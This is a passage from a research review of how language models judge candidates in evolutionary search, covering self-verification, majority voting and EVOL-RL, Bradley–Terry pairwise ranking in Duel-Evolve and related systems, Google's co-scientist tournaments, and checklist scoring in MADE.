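When models judged their own answers, however, the gains were small on every type of task. Models gained more from judging answers by other models in the same family, and the most from judging answers by other families. Models that were better at solving problems approved their own wrong answers more often. Song and colleagues had found that the relative gap grew steadily with the compute used to train a model, which suggested that self-judgment would improve with scale. But the newer reasoning models that Lu and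 colleagues tested, from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families, gained almost nothing from judging their own answers.

Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of answers from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already rejected the answers it can recognize as wrong, most of the remaining errors are ones it can't detect. On this account, the model already uses the gap between judging and solving when it generates answers, so a search can't use it again.

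Counting phrases is a crude way to measure checking, and judges may also approve wrong answers because the solutions resemble their own. Among pairs of different models, judges approved more wrong answers when the other model's solutions were more like theirs. The two explanations may both be right, and each is a reason to use a judge that differs from the generator.

### Code without execution

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, asked two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, whether their own programs were correct. The models had to answer yes or no without running anything or reasoning first. Compared with test results, and averaged over correct and incorrect programs, their answers were right 57% to 74% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

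At the upper end this looks useful. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, 55% of Qwen3-Coder's programs passed their tests, and the published rates imply that about 76% of the programs it approved passed. On BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that use software libraries, the corresponding figures are 40% and 46%.

But these figures pool many problems, and much of the models' apparent skill comes from recognising which problems they tend to fail. Campos and colleagues also compared right and wrong programs for the same problem, in Python, C++ and Java. Qwen3-Coder's confidence was higher for the right program in about 63% of these pairs, and in about 76% when pairs could also come from different problems. A search over programs for one task requires telling right from wrong programs within the same problem.

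Verdicts with written reasoning would probably be better. The researchers avoided them partly because gpt-oss would need about 1,100 tokens per program, and they acknowledge that answering directly lowers that model's accuracy. The figures therefore describe direct verdicts from two fairly small models, and a search that tested fewer candidates could use more tokens on each to get better verdicts.

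Campos and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations, using test results as labels. These classifiers resemble reward models because the labels bring in outside information, but what they learned didn't always carry over to new tasks. One classifier predicted which of Qwen3-Coder's verdicts to trust. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 on LiveCodeBench, where it was trained, and 0.48 on BigCodeBench.

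### Proofs in prose

Proofs written in ordinary language seem promising for a model judge, because a reader can follow an argument they could not have invented. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) introduces ProofGrader, a model-based grader, and compares its grades with expert marks from 0 to 7 on competition problems. When ProofGrader chose the best of 16 proofs, its choices averaged 4.14, compared with 2.48 for a judge that only called proofs right or wrong and 4.62 for choosing by human marks.

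ProofGrader comes close to the human choice, but it reads a reference solution and a marking scheme along with each proof. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) likewise brought model grades closer to human ones by deriving a marking scheme from reference solutions. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) does not treat its grader, which uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a perfect substitute for experts even with such help, and bases its main results on human marks.

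These are good results for grading with a reference solution, but a search for the first proof of an open statement has none to give the grader. The results therefore support the first premise much less than they seem to.

### When the candidates improve

The second premise is that judgment keeps up as a search finds better candidates. Song and colleagues varied the writer and the judge separately. With the same judge, the gain from filtering shrank as the writer became stronger, because a stronger writer's mistakes are harder to detect. *Variation in Verification* (2025) also reports that gains from a fixed judge, GPT-4o, were largest for writers of weak to medium strength.

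Repeated selection has a similar effect. In one test by Song and colleagues, answers competed in a knockout tournament, with the model picking the winner of each pair. Later rounds generally added less accuracy than earlier ones. The researchers suggest that the wrong answers still in the tournament are increasingly those the model tends to misjudge.

In another experiment, they trained models on answers the models themselves had approved, then repeated the process. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters.

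None of these experiments tests an evolutionary search directly. Their problems have a single right answer, whereas a search for faster code can benefit from a judge that only notices improvements. Most evolutionary systems also keep the model's weights fixed, so training does not erode its ability to propose variations. Still, each experiment suggests that self-judgment is most useful early, when many candidates are plainly bad. The first premise holds for some tasks and some models, and the evidence for the second is weaker.

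### Agreement and the loss of variety

Choosing the most common of several answers doesn't require the model to judge any of them. Huang and colleagues found that on grade-school mathematics, taking the most common of nine answers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 76.7% to 88.2%. A debate between copies of the model, which also used nine responses, reached 83.0%. On Stechly and colleagues' harder tasks, the most common of 15 answers did little better than a single answer.

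Whether voting picks the right answer depends on how the model's errors are distributed. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and spreads the other 70% over many wrong answers, the right answer wins the vote. If one wrong answer takes 40%, that answer wins, and drawing more samples only makes this more certain. Voting also needs answers that a program can match, so it doesn't work for essays or research plans, since two of them will almost never be identical.

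Agreement can serve as a training signal too. TTRL has a model answer each problem many times and rewards the answers that match the majority, without an answer key. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that this can raise the accuracy of single answers while reducing the range of problems the model can solve at all. They developed EVOL-RL to prevent this loss.

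EVOL-RL borrows two principles from evolution, using the majority for selection and novelty for variation. An answer that matches the majority earns a reward between 0.5 and 1, and any other valid answer earns between −1 and −0.5. Within each range, an answer earns more if its reasoning differs more from that of the other answers. A program calculates this difference by averaging the answer's similarity to its own group as a whole and its similarity to its nearest neighbor among all the answers, then subtracting the average from 1. It then rescales the results within each group. If two majority answers contain nearly identical reasoning and a third reasons differently, the third earns more. Two further adjustments to the training discourage the model from settling too early on one way of answering.

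Zhou and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition without the answers. The table shows the percentage of problems the model solved in a single attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts.

| | 2024, one attempt | 2024, 16 attempts | 2025, one attempt | 2025, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.0 | 32.4 | 5.5 | 30.0 |
| Majority only (TTRL) | 16.7 | 16.7 | 4.6 | 18.5 |
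| EVOL-RL | 20.6 | 40.9 | 17.1 | 42.0 |

After majority-only training, sixteen attempts at the 2024 problems solved no more of them than a single attempt did. By then the model apparently solved five of the thirty problems every time and never solved the others. Agreement among its answers gave almost no information about correctness, because the model agreed with itself whether it was right or wrong.

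EVOL-RL did better on every measure in the table, but the novelty reward was not the only reason. Removing one of the two further adjustments, a term that keeps the model's word choices varied, lowered the last figure from 42.0 to 27.8, while removing the novelty reward lowered it only to 37.4. In another experiment, with 500 training problems, removing the novelty reward did the most damage on the hardest tests.

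Zhou and colleagues also found large gains when they added the same three components to training with correct answers. Variety seems to help regardless of how answers are selected, so EVOL-RL's success is only partly evidence that agreement works as a judge. Islands and archives give an evolutionary search some of the same protection against losing variety.

### When the wrong answer is more convincing

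Self-judgment is hardest on problems where the model finds a common wrong answer more convincing than the right one. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers to such a problem. The right answer appears 300 times, one tempting wrong answer appears 200 times, and the other 500 are all different and wrong. In a fresh conversation, the model approves the right answer 50% of the time, the tempting one 80%, and each of the others 10%. It then does two more rounds of judging with the same approval rates, each time judging only the answers approved in the previous round.

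| | Right | Tempting | Other wrong | Share right | Approved in this pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 300 | 200 | 500 | 30% | |
| After one pass | 150 | 160 | 50 | 42% | 36% |
| After two passes | 75 | 128 | 5 | 36% | 58% |
| After three passes | 38 | 102 | 1 | 27% | 68% |

The first pass raises accuracy by 12 points by removing the obvious errors, so a study of one round of filtering would report a sizable gap. After that, the model is mostly choosing between the right answer and a tempting wrong one, and it approves the wrong one more often. If the search instead ranked answers by how often the model approved them over many repetitions, it would put the tempting answer first.

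A vote would have done better here because the right answer is still the most common at the start. But if the tempting answer appeared 400 times, it would also win the vote. EVOL-RL would then give the tempting answer a reward of at least 0.5 and the right answer a reward of at most −0.5.

EVOL-RL can keep the right answer from disappearing. Zhou and colleagues looked at problems where the majority was wrong and counted how often at least one other answer was right. Between two points in training on the 500 problems, this share fell from 45% to 38% with TTRL and rose from 45% to 56% with EVOL-RL. A right answer in the minority is useful if something later recognises it. An exact checker would need only one such answer among the thousand. A judge from another family of models might also recognise it, unless that judge too accepts the majority's mistake.

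The model's own verdicts don't reveal the problem, because the approval rate rises from 36% to 68% over the three passes (last column of the table), as it would if the answers were getting better.

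## Ranking candidates by the model's own pairwise preferences

A model that only approves or rejects each answer gives a search little information for ranking them. In *pairwise comparison*, the model instead judges which of two candidates is better. Each comparison orders only two candidates, so the search has to choose which pairs to compare and combine many results into a ranking.

### Why comparisons may be steadier than scores

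When a model rates essays from 1 to 10 in separate conversations, a search can use the ratings only if a 7 means the same thing every time. But the model may give an essay a 7 and then, when asked again, an 8. It may also give nearly every competent essay an 8, so the search can't use the ratings to choose between them. A pairwise comparison needs no scale, because the model is given both essays at once and can look for differences between them.

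In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025) compared pairwise judging with scoring on a fixed pool of 50 prompts for four kinds of question from MS MARCO, a question-answering dataset. Two judge models each chose the best prompt for each kind, once by comparing outputs in pairs and once by scoring outputs from 1 to 5. Comparing in pairs led to the better prompt in seven of the eight cases. The test scores used to determine which prompt was better also came from a language model, but it could see reference answers.

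*Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for evolving programs. A search guided by comparisons beat one guided by a judge's scores in eight of ten settings, tied in one and lost in one. The largest difference was in packing circles, where the total radius was 1.88 with comparisons and 1.12 with scores. But the score-guided search also used the scores to choose parents, so the searches differed in more than whether the model was asked for comparisons or scores.

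Both results favor comparisons, but comparisons have drawbacks. Scoring 50 candidates once each takes 50 judgments, while comparing every pair takes 1,225. The model's verdict can also depend on which candidate comes first in the prompt, and its verdicts can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual way to combine comparisons is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each candidate i a quality θᵢ and assumes that

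P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

Two candidates of equal quality each have a 50% chance of winning. A candidate with a quality 1 higher than its opponent's has a 73% chance, and one with a quality 2 higher has an 88% chance. Fitting the model means finding the qualities that make the observed verdicts most probable.

For example, suppose a judge prefers A to B in three of four comparisons, and B to C in three of four. A 75% chance of winning corresponds to a lead in quality of ln 3, or about 1.10. Only the differences matter, so we can set B's quality to 0, which puts A at 1.10 and C at −1.10. The judge has never compared A with C, but these values imply that A would win 90% of the time.

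Now suppose the judge also compares A with C four times and prefers each twice. No set of qualities matches all three results, and the best fit puts A at 0.34, B at 0 and C at −0.34.

| Pair | Observed wins for the first | Fitted chance that the first wins |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 of 4 | 58% |
| B and C | 3 of 4 | 58% |
| A and C | 2 of 4 | 67% |

The order is still A, B, C, but the gaps are much smaller. If the verdicts had been fully circular, with each candidate winning and losing equally often, the model would have given all three the same score.

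Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same formula on a different scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. An Elo system adjusts both ratings after each match instead of fitting all the results together, and an unexpected result changes them more than an expected one.

With either method, the fitted quality describes the judge's preferences, which may be wrong.

### How Duel-Evolve runs a search

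Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Duel-Evolve*, built an evolutionary search around this model in February 2026. A single language model writes the candidates and judges them. The search works on one problem at a time:

1. The model writes a first batch of candidates from the problem alone.
2. The system picks pairs of candidates. The model judges each pair twice, with the order swapped, and the system keeps the result only if the same candidate wins both times.
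3. The system fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the results so far. For each candidate this gives an estimated quality and a measure of how uncertain the estimate is.
4. The system picks several parents and puts them in a prompt with their estimated qualities. The model writes a new batch, and the system returns to step 2.

The fit also includes a mild assumption that qualities are close to zero. Without it, a candidate that had won its only comparison could get an infinite quality estimate. At the end, the system returns the candidate with the highest estimated quality.

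The system picks pairs and parents mainly by *Thompson sampling*. It draws a random value for each candidate from a normal distribution centred on the estimated quality, with a spread equal to the uncertainty, and takes the candidates with the highest draws. Suppose A has an estimated quality of 1.0 with a spread of 0.2, B has 0.6 with a spread of 1.0, and C has 0.6 with a spread of 0.1. B's draw will exceed A's about 35% of the time, and C's will exceed A's about 4% of the time. The system therefore spends more comparisons on B than on C, because B is much more likely to be the best.

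To limit wasted effort, the system also stops comparing candidates that are clearly worse than the best one and reserves some parent slots for recent candidates whose quality is still uncertain.

Judging each pair in both orders removes verdicts that favor a candidate only because it comes first. It doesn't remove a preference for confident wording, since the more confidently worded candidate would win in either order.

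### Results on mathematics and code

Karlekar and colleagues tested Duel-Evolve with Gemma-3-4b, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 150 multiple-choice problems from MathBench, divided equally between middle school, high school and college level. Accuracy rose from 57% to 90% in the first ten generations and reached 94% by generation 64, with 98% on middle school problems and 92% at each of the other two levels. The next best method was Feedback Descent, which keeps a single best answer and tries to improve it. The paper reports Duel-Evolve's lead over it as 20 points in one place and 22 in another.

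The second test ran the larger Gemma-3-27b on 99 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. After 200 generations, Duel-Evolve had solved 37.4% of them, as judged by hidden tests. This was over 12 percentage points better than Feedback Descent and the prompt optimiser GEPA, although the conference abstract of *Duel-Evolve* says over 11. GEPA was so slow on these problems that the researchers stopped it after 125 iterations and assumed its accuracy would have stayed the same.

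### Where the gains came from

On LiveCodeBench, the search used information from an external evaluator as well as the model's own judgment. Each problem comes with one to four public tests, and both the generating prompt and the judging prompt included their results. The judging prompt also listed what to look for, starting with whether the program runs and reads its input correctly. Feedback Descent and GEPA had the public tests too, so the comparison between methods is reasonable.

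Comparing Duel-Evolve with *Best-of-N* shows more clearly what evolution added, because Best-of-N samples randomly and picks the winner using the same comparisons. On LiveCodeBench, Best-of-N did better than both GEPA and Feedback Descent, so Duel-Evolve's lead over it was smaller than the headline 12 points. Much of the benefit on this benchmark seems to come from choosing well among varied programs.

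MathBench gave nearly the opposite result. Best-of-N did about as well as taking the most common answer, and far worse than Duel-Evolve. Finding the right option was easy, since even twelve random guesses among four options would include it 97% of the time. If the model's preferences alone explained Duel-Evolve's 94%, best-of-N should have done well too, though it may have had fewer answers to choose from. Something else in the loop must have helped, possibly the prompt, which includes six earlier attempts and an instruction to look for their mistakes.

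Duel-Evolve resembles the sequential sampling that Gideoni and colleagues tested, in which showing a model earlier programs helped even when they were not chosen by score. Karlekar and colleagues did not run Duel-Evolve with randomly chosen parents, which would have shown how much choosing parents by preference helped.

The methods also used very different amounts of computing. On MathBench, Duel-Evolve wrote 12 new answers per generation, or 1,800 in 150 generations, while Feedback Descent wrote one per round. But Duel-Evolve reached 90% after about 120 new answers, well above the final accuracy Feedback Descent reached with a similar number. Its MathBench lead therefore doesn't come just from writing more answers, although it also made many more judging calls. On LiveCodeBench, Duel-Evolve wrote up to 40 programs per generation, so comparing the methods by generation favors it more than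 on MathBench. All of these loops use far more computing than asking the model once.

Both Gemma models are fairly small, and neither is a reasoning model. Lu and colleagues found that newer reasoning models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers, possibly because the models had already checked them. Duel-Evolve may therefore help such models less, but nobody has shown whether it does.

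### Remembering critiques or remembering wins

Two systems from late 2025 also rely on comparisons, but they compare different things and keep different records.

| System | What it compares | What it remembers |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback Descent | A new candidate with the current best | The current best and the written feedback |
| Prompt Duel Optimizer | Two prompts' outputs on the same inputs | How often each prompt has beaten each other prompt |
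| Duel-Evolve | Two answers to one problem | All candidates, with qualities fitted to all comparisons |

In Feedback Descent, the evaluator gives a preference and a written explanation, for example that a drawn unicorn's legs should connect to its body. The system adds the explanation to its history whether or not the new candidate wins, and includes that history in the next prompt. The explanations give the model suggestions for what to change, which a preference alone would not.

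*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) measured how much the explanations matter in a search for molecules that might bind to six proteins. The score, averaged over the proteins, combined a docking program's estimate of binding strength with a measure of how drug-like the molecule was.

| Feedback to the model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Preference and explanation | 9.91 |
| Preference only | 8.17 |
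| None (independent samples) | 8.13 |
| Explanations shuffled between molecules | 7.81 |

Preferences alone barely improved on independent sampling. This may be partly because Feedback Descent keeps only the current best candidate, while a system that ranks its whole pool gets more information from each preference. The result is also weak evidence about self-judgment, because the docking program decided which molecule was better, and the explanations drew on chemical databases and standard software.

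A model was the judge in only one of the paper's tasks, writing code for illustrations in styles such as stained glass. After five rounds, Feedback Descent's images beat or tied with those from a single request for every subject and style. GPT-5-mini made both the comparisons that guided the search and the final ones, so the win rates show that the images suited the judge, not whether people would prefer them.

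Prompt Duel Optimizer searches for a prompt that works well across a whole task, without using correct answers. It ranks prompts by the *Copeland score*, which counts how many others each prompt beats more often than not. Like Duel-Evolve, it uses a form of Thompson sampling to choose pairs, and it occasionally adds altered versions of the current top-ranked prompt. In the main tests, Llama-3.3-70B wrote the prompts and judged their outputs.

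On 13 of 16 reasoning tasks, its prompts were more accurate than standard prompts and those from SPO, an earlier method that compares two prompts at a time and discards the worse one. On a task about working out who is lying, its prompts reached 94.2% accuracy, against 86.1% for the best alternative.

Results on individual tasks depended heavily on how good the judge was. Wu and colleagues counted how often the judge preferred the right answer when two prompts led to different ones, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. It did so 85% of the time on the lying task but only 59% on a task about geometric shapes. In a test with 20 prompts, a perfect judge would have found the best prompt within four rounds. The prompt Llama ranked highest came close to second best on the lying task and stayed between sixth and eighth on the geometry task.

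A judge that was right 59% of the time would eventually have found the best prompt if its errors had been independent. The lack of progress may mean that the errors consistently favored certain prompts, or that the test was too short. Replacing Llama with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge raised accuracy on the geometry task to 87% and led to a better prompt, but the search then no longer relied on self-judgment.

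Two checks suggest that Prompt Duel Optimizer's improvement over SPO is real but small. To test whether the search had only fit Llama's preferences, Wu and colleagues had models from other families rescore outputs from the MS MARCO tests. Prompt Duel Optimizer still led SPO under each of them, by 0.09 to 0.20 points on the five-point scale. Ten human raters also agreed with the direction of Llama's scores 87% of the time, on 20 examples.

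### A comparison at the accept-or-reject step

Liu and colleagues at Accenture published a pairwise validator in July 2026. It is meant to fit into existing evolutionary systems, which usually accept a changed program or prompt (the child) if it scores higher than its parent. The validator has a model compare the outputs of parent and child on three training examples and pick the better one each time. The child passes if it wins at least as many comparisons as the parent.

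The simplest version gives the model no further guidance. Another shows it three labelled examples. *Adaptive Focus* tells it which qualities to look for: accuracy alone, accuracy with sound reasoning, or overall quality. Another model call chooses between these every ten iterations. All three versions use a small labelled validation set to choose parents. *Soft Elo* works without the validation set. The model compares each child with its parent and three other candidates, and the resulting Elo ratings determine which candidates are likely to become parents.

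The main test added the validator to GEPA, using five model configurations on four tasks, with each model judging its own outputs. The paper emphasises that the best of six versions matched or beat ordinary GEPA in all 20 combinations. But picking the best of six after seeing the test scores invites the winner's curse, so it is more informative to follow each version across all 20 combinations:

| Version | Better / equal / worse than GEPA | Average difference |
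|---|---|---|
| Comparison only | 11 / 1 / 8 | +0.2 points |
| With labelled examples | 13 / 1 / 6 | +3.1 points |
| Adaptive Focus | 17 / 0 / 3 | +3.2 points |
| Soft Elo | 12 / 1 / 7 | +0.6 points |

On average, Adaptive Focus looks useful, and the plain comparison and Soft Elo look about as good as GEPA's own scores. But the results vary widely. Soft Elo was 10 points better than GEPA on one task with Qwen3-8B and 17.7 points worse on another. The test sets had only 30 or 50 items, so one item changes a result by two or three points.

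Liu and colleagues also put GEPA at a disadvantage by deliberately limiting its validation set to at most 30 examples. Hu and Tang found that a search that selects on so few cases often picks candidates that scored well by chance. The result therefore supports using a model's comparison in place of a noisy score, but not in place of a reliable one.

The method also relied on labels more than the name "reward-free" suggests. For every version, including Soft Elo, the reported result came from the prompt that scored best on the labelled validation set. According to an appendix, the validator runs after GEPA's own check on the training examples, and only children that pass both get a full validation. If the experiments ran that way, ordinary scores still filtered the candidates. The validator also increased the number of model calls to about 1.7 times GEPA's, or 2.4 times for Soft Elo.

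On programming tasks, where external evaluators were available, comparisons without any score did better than the usual search in four of ten settings and worse in the other six. The best circle packings came from using both, with the validator used to accept programs and the full evaluator used to choose parents. In ADRS, another system for evolving code, this raised the total radius from 1.92 to 2.25 when Qwen3-8B judged its own programs.

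### Google's AI co-scientist

Google's AI co-scientist, introduced in February 2025, uses comparisons to rank research hypotheses, which no program can score. Several agents built on Gemini models propose hypotheses, review them, rank them and combine or rewrite the best ones. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe the ranking as an Elo tournament in which each new hypothesis starts at 1,200 points. Matches between top-ranked hypotheses are simulated scientific debates over several turns, each ending with a decision about which hypothesis is better. Another agent helps arrange the matches and keep the ideas varied.

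The tournament can use outside information. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a system that checks claims against the scientific literature and draws on databases such as ChEMBL, which covers drug-like molecules, and UniProt, which covers proteins. Scientists can also add reviews that influence the ranking.

Elo ratings are relative, so a high rating shows only that a hypothesis tends to win debates against the others in the pool. The developers compared ratings with accuracy on questions with known answers and found that higher-rated answers were right more often. This is good evidence that the debates can pick out correct answers to such questions, but weaker evidence that they can do the same for new hypotheses, because a model may have learned the known answers in training.

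Laboratory tests address open questions directly, but only for a few hypotheses. In one project, the system proposed existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, and researchers tested some of them on cells, alone and in combination. A drug that works on cells may still fail in patients, and *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that positive results of this kind support only the claim that the system, with experts guiding the process, produced candidates that worked under particular laboratory conditions.

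Such successes are also weak evidence that the tournament ranks hypotheses well. If experts choose a few promising hypotheses from near the top, a good result may be due to the generating model, the literature search, the experts or the ranking. Testing the ranking would require sending some low-rated hypotheses to the laboratory as well, without telling the experimenters which were which, and checking whether the high-rated ones succeeded more often.

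Some further support has appeared since 2025. The paper was published in *Nature* on 19 May 2026, and Nature Asia noted the developers' position that a scientist would always be involved. PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* describes a study in *Advanced Science* in which the system suggested drug candidates for liver fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the liver. The study extends the evidence to another disease, but it is not an independent test because the researchers worked in partnership with Google.

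## Scoring candidates against a checklist with a model judge

A checklist can measure how close a candidate is to what the user asked for, while a pairwise comparison shows only which of two candidates the judge prefers. A person or a model splits a vague goal into yes-or-no requirements, a model judge checks each candidate against them, and the share of requirements a candidate meets becomes its fitness signal.

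### One broad question about quality

Earlier searches for creative text used a single broad question instead of a checklist. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) introduced QDAIF, a MAP-Elites search for texts such as short stories about a spy and a politician. One language model wrote the texts. A second, fine-tuned model was asked whether each text was good or fitted the topic, and the quality score was based on the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". The second model also sorted the texts by traits such as romance or horror.

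Six people, all co-authors or their colleagues, then rated a sample of texts from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them. Two people read each text, for a total of 280 ratings. Human ratings generally rose with the model's scores, but not among texts that the model scored above 0.995 out of 1, the range from which a search takes its winners. The researchers suspect that the search had found phrasings the model overrated.

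QDAIF clearly beat every baseline on the model's scores. But human raters gave its texts an average of 3.90, compared with 4.13 for a baseline that reused one fixed prompt and 3.53 for a search that kept only the texts with the highest model scores. Each average covers just 15 texts, so the order is uncertain, but there is no sign here that selecting harder on the model's score produced better writing. QDAIF also aimed for variety, and it scored about the same as the fixed prompt on a human measure that combined variety and quality (0.772 and 0.767).

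### A chart request in five checks

Suppose a user wants a clearly labelled line chart comparing monthly rainfall in Oslo and Bergen. A checklist might contain five questions:

1. Is it a line chart?
2. Is there a line for each city?
3. Is there a title?
4. Does the vertical axis show the unit?
5. Does a legend identify the lines?

Chart A lacks only the legend and scores 0.8. Chart B passes all five checks and scores 1.0, but its code swaps the two cities' figures, so every value is wrong. The search keeps chart B. A sixth check on the data would help only if the judge also had the rainfall figures, and then a short program could compare them with the plotted values more reliably.

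Equal weights also let chart C tie with chart A, because chart C passes four of the five checks even though it leaves out Bergen and is useless for a comparison. Once several charts score 1.0, the checklist can't rank a readable one above one with overlapping labels.

Checklists make judgments more consistent. In *InFoBench*, Qin, Song and colleagues (2024) had three experts evaluate models' answers to 50 instructions, first with an overall score from 1 to 5 and then with yes-or-no questions. The researchers used each method to decide which of two models had answered better. The experts' agreement was 0.28 with overall scores and 0.53 with the questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4's answers to the questions matched the experts' majority 89% of the time, or 87% on the harder instructions, and cost $19, compared with $1,416 for the experts.

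A judge that is right 87% of the time still gives noisy scores on a short checklist. If its errors are independent, a chart that truly passes all five checks will outscore one that passes four about 61% of the time, tie with it 27% of the time, and score lower 11% of the time.

An accurate judge also doesn't help when the checklist is missing a question. *XIFBench* (2025) used GPT-4o to write its checklists, and two people checked a sample for completeness, defined as covering every constraint the instruction explicitly stated. The rainfall list could pass this check without a question about whether the data is correct, because users rarely state that requirement. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their questions cover what an instruction asks for and leave out truthfulness.

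### How MADE runs a search

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*, built a search around checklists in November 2025. Their system, MADE, gives language models three roles:

1. The *decomposer* splits the user's instruction into requirements that a judge can check separately.
2. The *creator* writes four solutions. The system runs any code, for example to draw a chart, and drops solutions that fail.
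3. The *judge* marks each requirement 0 or 1 and writes comments on what to fix. A solution's fitness is its average mark.
4. The system carries the best solutions over unchanged and uses the top two as parents. The creator revises them using the judge's comments until there are four solutions again.

The search repeats the last two steps for up to three rounds, stopping early if a solution satisfies every requirement. It produces at most 13 solutions per task, so it has few chances to find ones the judge overrates.

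The creator was gpt-4.1-nano and the judge was gpt-4o, a stronger model whose comments can give the creator information it lacks. Zhao and colleagues report no test in which the creator judged its own work.

The experiments used four benchmarks: DevAI (small AI software projects), InFoBench (instructions with many constraints), BiGGen Bench (varied tasks such as planning and reasoning), and MatPlotBench (requests for scientific charts).

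| Benchmark and measure | Before evolution | After MADE | Final scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DevAI, requirements met | 48.5% | 61.9% | not stated |
| DevAI, tasks fully solved | 3.64% | 1.82% | not stated |
| InFoBench hard set, all requirements met | 72% | 95% | not stated |
| BiGGen Bench, average from 1 to 5 | 4.28 | 4.90 | judge agent |
| MatPlotBench, average from 0 to 100 | 46.2 | 59.9 | judge agent |

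For DevAI, "before evolution" means the best of the first four solutions. For the other benchmarks, it means a single answer from a model (gpt-4.1-mini for MatPlotBench).

On BiGGen Bench and MatPlotBench, the judge agent supplied both the fitness signal and the reported result. If it overrates some kind of answer, the search will favor that kind and the final score will also rise. The gains on these two benchmarks therefore show that the search can raise gpt-4o's scores, which is necessary but not sufficient for the method to work.

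### Who wrote the requirements

Zhao and colleagues say in one place that the decomposer produces the list of requirements and in another that the list is predefined. They do not state which kind of list they used for each benchmark. Three of the benchmarks come with criteria written by people. Expert annotators created DevAI's tasks and their 365 requirements. For InFoBench's hard set, one expert wrote each set of questions and another checked it. BiGGen Bench has a hand-written scoring guide for every input, according to *SPRI* (2025). MatPlotBench supplies a reference image for each chart.

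If MADE searched with the benchmarks' own checklists, the creator received feedback on the same questions that decided its final score. The results would then provide little evidence about the decomposer, which a user with only a vague goal would depend on. If the decomposer wrote the checklists, the benchmarks' criteria are a partly independent test, and the gains on DevAI and InFoBench are more impressive.

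### Software projects

The best DevAI baseline, a coding system called GPT-Pilot, met 39.9% of requirements. The same figure appears in *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark and compared three kinds of judge on the same GPT-Pilot projects. Human experts agreed, after long discussion, that the projects met 29.0% of requirements. A judging agent that could open and read the project files put the figure at 39.9%, and a plain model judge put it at 4.1%. MADE's 22-point lead over GPT-Pilot is therefore hard to interpret unless the same judge scored both.

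The comparison within MADE is cleaner. Requirements met rose by 13.4 points over three rounds, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the whole gain to evolution. But the full search cost $0.28 per task, four times the $0.07 cost of the first four solutions. The comparison lacks a control in which the creator writes 16 independent solutions for about the same money and the judge picks the best.

During evolution, the number of requirements met rose from about 177 to 226, but the number of fully solved tasks fell from two of 55 to one, a drop that could easily be chance. A score based on the share of requirements met gives no extra credit for the last one, so a search can raise the score by meeting easier requirements without completing more tasks. A user who needs working software may prefer a score that rewards completion.

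The fall is also odd because MADE stops as soon as it finds a solution that satisfies every requirement, so a project solved in the first batch should stay solved. Either the two figures come from separate runs, or the final scoring differed from the scoring used for selection.

### Instructions and charts

The InFoBench result is the most persuasive of the four, because many of its questions have clear answers, such as whether a text contains exactly ten reviews. Padding does not explain the improvement, since the average response went from 2,025 characters before the search to 1,987 after. But a 95% pass rate is reliable only if the judge is very accurate. The hard instructions average 6.3 requirements each, and a judge that misses even a few violations will pass many responses that should fail.

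On MatPlotBench, Zhao and colleagues also ran the search without the judge's written comments, giving the creator only a score. The benchmark score fell from 59.9 to 54.3, compared with 46.2 for a single answer. The comments account for about 40% of the gain over a single answer, and selection and extra attempts account for the rest. If the judge saw the reference image during the search, its comments may have described the finished chart to the creator, which could not happen for a real user who has no reference image.

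The evidence that a model can score charts reliably is also weaker than it first appears. *MatPlotAgent* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, found a correlation above 0.8 between human scores and those of an earlier model, GPT-4V. But it compared average scores over random subsets of charts, and a judge can get averages right while often misranking two versions of the same chart. OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4V, and later studies such as *DatawiseAgent* (2025) use GPT-4o instead.

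*Drawing Pandas* (2024) compared GPT-4o with one human rater chart by chart, which is closer to what a search needs. The human scored how well each chart followed its description. GPT-4o's scores for the same quality correlated with the human's at 0.85. Its scores for visual match to a reference image, the kind MatPlotBench uses, correlated with the human's at 0.66.

### Consistent is not the same as correct

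To further support their judge, Zhao and colleagues tested its reliability by having it score the same charts several times. They calculated the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between charts rather than between repeated scores of the same chart. For single scores, it was 0.895 when they increased the randomness of the judge's output and 0.933 when they rescaled the images or added noise. Averaging ten scores raised the 0.895 to 0.988.

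These figures show good consistency, but they do not measure correctness. Suppose three charts deserve 90, 60 and 30, and a judge gives them 40, 60 and 80 every time. Its intraclass correlation is 1, even though it ranks the charts in reverse order.

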